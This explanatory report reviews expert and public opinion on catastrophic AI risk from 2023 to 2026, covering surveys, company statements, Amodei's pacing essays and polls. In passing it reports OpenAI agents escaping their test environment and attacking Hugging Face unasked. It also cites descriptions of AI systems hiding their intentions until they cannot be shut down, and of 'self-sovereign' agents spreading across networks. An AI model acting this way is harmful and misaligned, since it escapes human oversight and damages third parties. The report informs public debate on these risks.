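| The same | June–July 2024 | Are there more benefits or more risks? | 54% more benefits, 9% more risks |
| 111 AI experts (Field) | Published 2025 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77–78% agree |
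| 272 AI risk specialists (Saeri and colleagues) | September–November 2025 | Chance of over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar harm within five years, for each risk | Mean of 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Median 62% |
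| The same | May–June 2026 | Chance of AI killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| 111 national security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | April–July 2026 | Estimated risk of AI catastrophe, compared with the highest acceptable risk | At or above the limit for a majority |
| 362 foreign policy experts (Brandt and Segal) | April–June 2026 | How coherent will AI governance be in 2035? | Over 80% expect it to be more fragmented than coherent |

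Wording clearly accounts for the differences within a single group. The same LEAP experts gave 62% for one kind of disaster and a few per cent for another, and most UCL respondents ticked misinformation on a list but few named it unprompted. Wording probably also explains why UCL's 3% sounds so much less alarming than AI Impacts' 5%, since both teams surveyed people who publish AI research and there is no sign that their respondents held very different views.

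The gap between those researchers and the safety leaders comes mostly from who answered. The leaders gave 25%, while AI Impacts' respondents had given 5% for a longer period, 100 years. Some of the difference may come from the leaders' question, which covered every cause, and from its timing, more than two years later, when AI was much more capable. But the safety community was already several times more worried than other researchers before ChatGPT. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reported 50% for the Harvard audience, which answered nearly the same question as AI Impacts' respondents.

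Field's survey is the clearest evidence that the choice of respondents matters, because everyone rated the same statements. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The survey included very few safety researchers, which weakens this evidence.

The effects of question wording and choice of respondents are harder to separate when comparing the Delphi study with LEAP. The Delphi specialists gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, while LEAP's experts gave at most a 1% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap between their Delphi estimates and those of earlier forecasting tournaments partly to their lower threshold for catastrophe. The gap with LEAP could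 also reflect their choice of risk specialists, or their use of means where LEAP reports medians.

The table also cannot show whether experts became more worried between 2024 and 2026, because each row has a different question, a different group or both. Field and Saeri et al. both questioned the same people again, but after showing them a short text or other experts' answers. LEAP repeated a question after nine months, but it was about how important AI would be.

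## July to December 2026: company staff and executives call for a slower pace

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to pause parts of its work on new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Over the following months, employees of the leading AI companies, and then several chief executives, argued in public that AI development should slow down or that the world needed a way to slow it. The surveys of spring and early summer had closed just before these events, and the evidence for these views consists instead of signatures, posts, essays and testimony.

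### What the July statement asked for

On 28 July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. The published list has 1,171 signatories.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research. That could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that builds more capable AI systems. The signatories saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow too fast for people to understand or control the results, so society might need to buy time. But every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had a way to slow everyone at once. Their only request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

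The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, though some news reports implied that they had. The Australian professional body ACS reported that more than 1,250 researchers had "begged the US government to slow down AI development". The tools the signatories supported would presumably include ways to check whether a rival was keeping to an agreement, and an engineer who doubted that anyone would ever need them could still sign. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories may have had the regulatory climate in mind. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its own after officials examined its capabilities.

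The signatories included people who run the research that a slowdown would affect, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. No Meta leader had signed the 2023 extinction statement.

Signatories gave varied reasons in the 76 personal comments published with the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google argued more mildly that if AI will be as transformative as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating what AI systems can do, but still called the recent pace of progress "a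 shock".

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives often softened their language for the press.

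The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that Coxon's thread received more than 170 million views within days. Chivers reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) that Coxon complained the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes". On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced one of AI's most impressive achievements, a solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

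Colleagues and former competitors backed him. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term".

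In October, Coxon testified at a New York City Council hearing that the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn described in detail. He said that researchers did not know how to fully control any AI system, and that AI was close to doing the research that improves it. He also said that he had, in a sense, been trying to automate himself in his last job, and that AI now wrote most of the code while people checked it less carefully than before. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, described a group of superintelligent systems that would hide their intentions until people could no longer shut them down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worried that companies might keep control of AI and use it to become dictators or oligarchs.

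| Person | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic | People lose control of AI, if development continues on its current path | Over 50% |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | AI takes over human civilisation | About a third |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | AI leads to human extinction | At least 10% |
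| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near term | "Meaningful risk" |

Averaging these estimates would make little sense. They cover different outcomes, since people could lose control of AI without everyone dying, and all five people chose to speak, so they may not be representative. An estimate of 10% is less unusual than the news coverage implied. In 2023, 47% of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' basic question gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment.

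Hubinger's estimate is more extreme than it looks, though, because it covers only ten years and only the death of every human being. A few months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, even if progress was rapid. Hubinger's probability was at least twice as high.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

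Amodei published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), four days after Coxon resigned. He wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He said two developments had convinced him of this "over the last few months". The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as AI systems became better at building their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack, and he feared what more capable agents with the same faults might do.

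Amodei still thought the 2023 pause letter had been premature. The blogger Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, summarises his argument that the models of that time could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and that studying their alignment was therefore like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about what researchers could have learned during a six-month pause in 2023, but a less persuasive objection to setting up rules then, since governments and companies can take years to agree on them.

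Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would then govern the pace of development together. Finally, the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls on AI technology.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Amodei explained that although Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

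Two days later, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that company heads Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had also endorsed slowing down. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already published a personal essay about "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks. Axios reported that he wrote that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

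### Older beliefs and new positions

Most of these people had feared an AI catastrophe for years. Musk had warned of one in 2014 and Altman in 2015, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the extinction statement. Amodei had worked on AI's risks since 2016, and in January 2026 he published an essay warning of a "real danger" of damage on the scale of civilisation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hubinger and Christiano both worked on AI safety, where people had given high estimates of the risk before. Their statements in September are therefore weak evidence that they had become more worried.

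Amodei had long argued that a careful company could make AI safer by competing at the frontier, but he now thought that care would not be enough unless progress also slowed. Hassabis's support was less of a change. In her comment on the July statement, Stephanie Chan of Google had named him among the AI leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

Employees had also become more candid. Few had previously put their names to a probability of human extinction, and fewer had accused their employers of recklessness. Coxon's account is particularly useful because he had worked on making models more capable rather than safer, so he had not taken the job to prevent a catastrophe. But one resignation does not show how many pretraining researchers agreed with him.

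By the autumn of 2026, company staff were describing the early stages of an intelligence explosion, which had been only a thought experiment for decades, as part of their jobs. In 2023 Anthropic had listed the use of AI in AI research as something that could accelerate catastrophic risk, and its staff could now cite measurements. The company told prospective investors that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of their own code. METR, an independent evaluator, found evidence that using AI had nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's development work.

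Insiders can see how much of their own research AI now does. They have less of an advantage over outsiders in predicting what goals a superhuman system would have or whether people could stop it, because nobody has seen one.

### The case against slowing down

The Trump administration objected that China would not also slow down. The US Treasury's response began "We can't pause", according to Axios. Donald Trump opposed a slowdown for the same reason, although 64% of Americans in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear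 arms treaties (*Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

Someone who makes these objections to the remedy may still think the danger is serious. By late November the administration had accepted parts of Amodei's plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he noted that a White House accord had recommended steps on outside evaluators similar to Anthropic's, and that the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

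Others rejected the fear itself. In October, Yann LeCun, who runs his own AI company, argued against slowing development. Klainerman, who is outside the industry, argued at greater length. He called predictions that AI would soon kill everyone irresponsible, and he expected Coxon's warning to inspire a moralising movement that would demand a halt to AI research. He mainly objected that people use "self-improvement" to describe very different things. The program AlphaZero became better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a framework that people had designed. AlphaEvolve goes further by proposing better algorithms, including some that engineers use to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman thought neither came close to a process that keeps accelerating without human help.

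He compared the problem to creating life in a laboratory. Chemists can make many of the parts of a cell but cannot get them to sustain one another, and he thinks creating an AI that continually redesigns itself would be even harder. He also asked what measure of success an AI could have followed to discover calculus or to get from Newton's physics to Einstein's.

The comparison with chemistry is loose, because chemists are trying to start a process that has never run in a laboratory, whereas AI companies already have a working research process and are handing it to machines one step at a time. Klainerman is more persuasive when he says that solving hard problems does not prove the ability to invent new concepts. But recursive self-improvement may not need a discovery on the scale of calculus. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) points out that because a model's size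 matters so much, a few better algorithms might be enough for an AI to train a successor more powerful than itself.

Conitzer, who studies AI and game theory, also ran a small experiment. As an ordinary user, he gave an AI model a single instruction to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did. When he asked for improvements, it tried several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was poor, as he expected with so little computing power. His main conclusion was that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps without help.

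### Critics who wanted the companies to go further

Other critics thought the companies were still moving far too fast. On 18 November, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, publicised a joint statement urging people to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, wrote that Anthropic's executives "wear two faces", warning the public about recursive self-improvement while telling investors it was a competitive advantage. The institute pointed out that earlier in the year Anthropic had dropped its promises to pause unsafe development.

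The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, claimed that "most experts" believe people would lose control of AI that builds its own successors. The institute cited no survey to support this. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent was undecided even about whether an intelligence explosion was likely.

The signatories included a co-founder of Hugging Face, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Five days later, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguished AI safety from "AI doom". Opposition to Anthropic's plans is therefore weak evidence that someone expects extinction. People could also sign because they mainly feared the power of one company.

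On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

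He proposed that the law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. But he considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought people could build AI safely and, with the right choices, make the risks "very small".

The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but said it did not go far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. By Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so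 a slowdown in the United States alone could not provide that much time. Lifland therefore wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to reach an international agreement.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported several of Amodei's proposals for legislation but considered even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, other companies will not become safe by copying those practices. A LessWrong commenter gave Anthropic more credit, noting that it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety.

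Amodei and these critics agreed that AI could be catastrophic but disagreed about how hard alignment is, and therefore about how much time researchers need.

### Why a worried company might keep building

Tegmark considered it hypocritical for a company to warn about a technology while racing to build it. The executives replied, in effect, that it would not help for one company to stop alone. Conitzer's paper uses a simple model to show when this defense is valid.

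Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting it gives a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to both players. If neither starts, both get 0. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If both start and the second project adds as much danger as the first, each gets 1 − 2*r*. But a second project may add no danger, because self-improving AI may either end humanity or not, regardless of who builds it. In that case, each gets 1 − *r*.

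| Expected damage *r* | If the risks add up | If a second project adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and each gains 1/2 | Both start, and each gains 3/4 |
| 3/4 | Both start, and each loses 1/2 | Both start, and each gains 1/4 |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either both start and each loses 1/2, or neither starts |

When the risks add up and *r* is 3/4, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither started. When *r* is 3/2, starting is foolish even for a selfish player, because it harms that player more than it helps.

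The bottom right-hand cell is closest to what the executives argued. A player loses 3/2 by holding back while the other goes ahead, but only 1/2 by going ahead too. A player in that position could sincerely call for a joint halt and keep building until one was agreed. Conitzer compares the players to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable, who each keep lighting candles because the other will probably do so anyway. He thinks they ought to be able to agree to stop.

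The excuse holds only if one more project adds no danger. Amodei undermines that assumption in his second essay when he accepts that being the leading company "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's work speeds up its rivals, it adds some risk, and holding back would reduce the danger even without an agreement. The model shows that people can race and still be truly afraid, but it doesn't settle whether Tegmark's charge is fair. Conitzer's impression was that many of the employees raising the alarm were entirely sincere.

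### Academics in 2017 and 2026

Conitzer also describes first-hand how academics' attitudes had changed. He attended an event at Asilomar in 2017, when deep learning had taken off but the first GPT model did not yet exist. He remembers three groups there: people from the technology industry, academic AI researchers like himself, and futurists. One woman sat down beside him and first asked when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. He writes that the academics disliked such speculation because the AI winters had led their field to prefer rigorous results to predictions.

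In October 2026 Conitzer went to another event, run by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, where recursive self-improvement was arguably the main topic. Most people there considered it a bad and urgent development. The mood was generally friendly and fairly upbeat, but one man seemed as if he had just learned that he had a year to live. People were no longer easy to sort into groups. Academics were still somewhat more cautious about the future, but Conitzer thought they had less need to speculate because AI could already do so much. It had become very hard to find a specific task that AI researchers were sure AI would not soon be able to do. Some attendees told him that AI would surpass people at every cognitive task before long, yet they seemed to live as before.

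Conitzer's working group had to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One member refused to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions such as better cybersecurity, a deep understanding of alignment, and making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks their conditions varied so widely because they were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a more powerful version of existing AI, some imagined AI running factories and robots, and others imagined a system whose thinking people could not follow.

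This recollection suggests that what a cautious academic could discuss without embarrassment changed markedly between the two events. It cannot show what academics in general believed in either year, because it is one person's account and both events attracted people interested in the future of AI.

Recent survey evidence on AI researchers is thin. Sandle reported on 7 November that more than half of respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, and took this as a sign that unease had spread beyond safety campaigners. It is unclear who ran the survey, who was sampled and how the question was worded, so the figure deserves little weight. A majority in a random sample of published AI researchers would suggest a considerable change since 2023, when about 35% told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic. But if the respondents were like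 the people at the FAR.AI event, a bare majority would be surprisingly low.

The result also combines slowing down, which Amodei wants, with stopping, which he refuses to do. Some respondents may have favoured a slowdown only if China and every major company joined it, and a single percentage cannot show how many.

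## What the public has told pollsters

There are many more polls of the general public than of AI researchers, but few repeat the same question. Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI capture opinion at a single time and that comparable long-run data are rare. The few repeated questions show that Americans' unease about AI grew sharply between 2022 and 2023, but it is much less clear whether more Americans now expect AI to end humanity.

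### More concerned than excited

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has the longest regular series. It asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the results for six years.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
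|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the share with evenly mixed feelings fell by ten points and the share who were mainly excited fell by five. The concerned share then barely moved for three years, although AI became far more capable. But concern has kept rising among adults under 30.

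The Pew Research Center questioned 3,488 adults for its latest survey between 22 and 28 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points. Pew questioned its panel entirely online until June 2024 and now also interviews some people by phone, but the big jump came before that change.

The median AI researcher's probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% over roughly the same months as the jump. The two results are compatible because Pew asks about daily life and does not mention catastrophe, so someone who worries that children will stop writing their own essays counts as concerned. In another report, Pew Research Center (2025) found that far more Americans expected AI to erode people's creative thinking and relationships than to improve them. Many people's feelings are also fairly mild. When YouGov (2026), an online pollster,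 let 1,099 adults choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, more chose "cautious" (54%) than "concerned" (47%).

### The end of the human race

In June 2018, before ChatGPT was released, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how high-level machine intelligence would affect humanity in the long run. About 12% chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. That share cannot be compared with the 5% chance of extinction that the median AI researcher gave, because someone who gave those odds would normally have chosen a milder answer.

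YouGov has asked a more direct question several times since 2023. In *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19% of 20,810 American adults were very concerned on 3 April that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 27% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. When YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults on 20 November, the total was 43%. MarketingProfs reported a total of 36% from YouGov's survey of 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024.

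The drop from 43% to 36% is larger than sampling error would usually produce. The April 2023 figure may have been unusually high, since the pause letter was less than two weeks old. The question was also the last of three, and respondents had already read in an earlier one that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". Still, the decline suggests that fear of extinction can fade while general unease about AI stays the same, as it did in Pew's surveys.

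Concern about extinction then rose between March and June 2025, according to YouGov (2025). Over the same period, the share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell.

Changes in concern between 2023 and September 2026 depended heavily on people's politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates became much less worried, the overall share must have grown.

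"Concerned" is also hard to interpret, so YouGov's series can show changes in worry but not how likely people think extinction is. One person may be very concerned about a 1% chance because the outcome would be so terrible, while another may think extinction quite likely but be resigned to it and say "not very concerned".

### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters polled the public soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, asking how large a risk there was that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk: 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The margin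 of error was 2.2 points.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that 22% of respondents saw a very small risk or none. The headline overstates the result, because the poll asked about the size of the risk and a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified. Kamala Harris's 2024 voters were more likely than Donald Trump's to see at least a moderate risk (70% to 60%), but the two groups were equally likely to answer "almost certain".

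Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found a higher figure, with 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of misuse rather than the escaped superintelligence that Coxon and his colleagues described. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though that includes harms far short of human extinction.

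These figures cannot be joined into one line.

| Date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 US adults (YouGov) | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat |
| August 2023 | Registered US voters (WIOD's *Poll* (2023)) | Could AI someday threaten the existence of the human race? | 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans say yes |
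| November 2023 | 1,989 US adults (YouGov) | Same as April 2023 | 43% very or somewhat |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 US adults (MarketingProfs) | Same as April 2023 | 36% very or somewhat |
| October 2025 | Americans (Yahoo and YouGov) | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters (Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*) | How likely is humanity to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
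| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults (The Express Tribune) | How large is the risk that AI could destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher |
| Released 30 September 2026 | US adults (Quinnipiac University) | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |

Much of the movement in the table must come from differences between the questions. Read as a single series, the table would mean that fear rose sharply in the summer of 2023, fell sharply by November, halved between October 2025 and June 2026, and then more than doubled by September. Almost anyone can agree that AI *could someday* pose a threat, including people who think it very unlikely, but fewer will say that extinction is *likely*. "Moderate risk" falls between the two, and a respondent who considers 5% moderate would count towards the 63% in September but not towards the 27% in June.

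The respondents also differ, since some polls survey registered voters and others survey all adults. Public First's poll was an ordinary online survey, whereas some other pollsters draw people at random from panels built to represent the country.

### Before and after September

Quinnipiac avoided most of these problems by asking an identical question in March and again in September, after that month's warnings. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite, which the university described as little changed from March. This is the cleanest comparison available, and it suggests that the warnings had little effect on what people expected from AI in their own lives. It does not show whether the warnings changed anyone's mind about extinction.

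Questions about the speed of AI development give a rougher comparison. In the AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Ortutay and Sanders report that the poll sampled 2,140 adults from a panel designed to represent the population, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 75% said "too quickly", so the September result does not indicate a surge.

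An Economist/YouGov poll on 9–11 May had found an even higher figure, 71% (YouGov, 2026). Most Americans therefore thought AI was moving too fast well before the heads of the leading companies agreed.

The parties may have moved apart. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. Trump had come out against a slowdown by then, which might explain the difference, but so might the change of pollster and wording.

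Some evidence suggests that worry did rise. YouGov headlined its poll of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. People may well have become more worried about AI's risks to society without expecting more harm in their own lives. No pollster appears to have published results from a question about extinction asked both just before and just after the warnings, so the size of any change in that fear is unknown.

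The policy people favor also depends on the options a poll gives them. When Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% preferred a pause and 31% preferred to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who say they want a pause would probably settle for a slowdown if offered one.

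### Where experts and the public disagree

In 2024 Pew asked 1,013 AI experts and the American public the same questions, and it published the comparison in 2025. The two groups disagreed most about whether AI would be good for people. Some 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with only 17% of the public. The public was also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (64%, compared with 39% of the experts).

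The University College London survey of AI researchers found something similar in Britain. O'Donovan's team took several questions from the Office for National Statistics' 2023 survey of the British public. Of the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, compared with 57% of the public, and 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. Thirty-six per cent of the public did not believe AI could have any positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

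The two groups' views on harms were much closer. O'Donovan and colleagues report that both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime in their top three. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction. The researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later than the public, so small differences mean little, but researchers working in Britain gave broadly similar answers to those working elsewhere.

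Luye Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared AI scientists with the public. Scientists were nearly twice as likely as the public to see both high risks and high benefits (40.9% against 21.2%), and almost five times as likely to be simply positive (20.6% against 4.4%). The public was more often sceptical (25.3% against 9.5%). If the sceptics also saw high risks, as the label suggests, then roughly half of each group did, and the groups disagreed mainly about the benefits.

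None of these comparisons includes both groups' estimates of the probability of extinction, so they cannot show whether experts or the public fear it more. Some indirect evidence suggests that knowing more about technology does not make people much less afraid. YouGov asked Americans about the possibility that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Of those who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all respondents. In the late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs described, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI feared that it would end humanity, compared with 36% overall. But people can overestimate their own knowledge, and some of those who said they knew a great deal may have learned about AI from the people most worried about it.

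Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Yet 72% of respondents to the late 2024 YouGov survey were not concerned about losing their own job or working hours to AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier polls, found that people in North America and Europe also expected AI to increase unemployment but mostly did not expect it to replace them. Experts would therefore be wrong to dismiss many people's fear about jobs as simple self-interest.

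### Fear and priority

Most registered voters in the US who think AI is likely to end humanity do not consider AI one of their top two political issues. Lakshya Jain polled 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of those voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. The share who thought extinction was likely and did not list AI was 25%.

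That leaves about 2% of all voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen put AI in their top two. These fractions are approximate because the published figures are rounded. Expecting extinction seems to have made voters only slightly more likely to rank AI as a top issue.

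The poll does not support Jain's headline, which describes the 25% as people who "don't care", because a voter can care a great deal about the third or fourth item on a list. When pollsters ask about each goal separately, respondents can call all of them important. About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. It is harder for AI to place high in a ranking, because it has to displace another issue, such as the cost of living.

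People also readily choose safety over faster AI. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14% thought the reverse. A politician who supports strict rules for AI may therefore have most voters' agreement but win few votes because of it.

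AI has also ranked below older dangers as a cause of extinction. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity, but at least four other possible causes worried more people. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. In earlier YouGov polling that also allowed up to three choices, about 17% picked AI or robots. Fewer people would probably have named AI without a list to prompt them, just as few of UCL's researchers named existential risk.

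A 2023 survey of American adults estimated that 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. But 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and fewer than 10% worried a lot.

People live with the possibility of nuclear war in much the same way, and many may see nothing they can do about either danger. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, said he worried most that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, in which robots kill almost everyone, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

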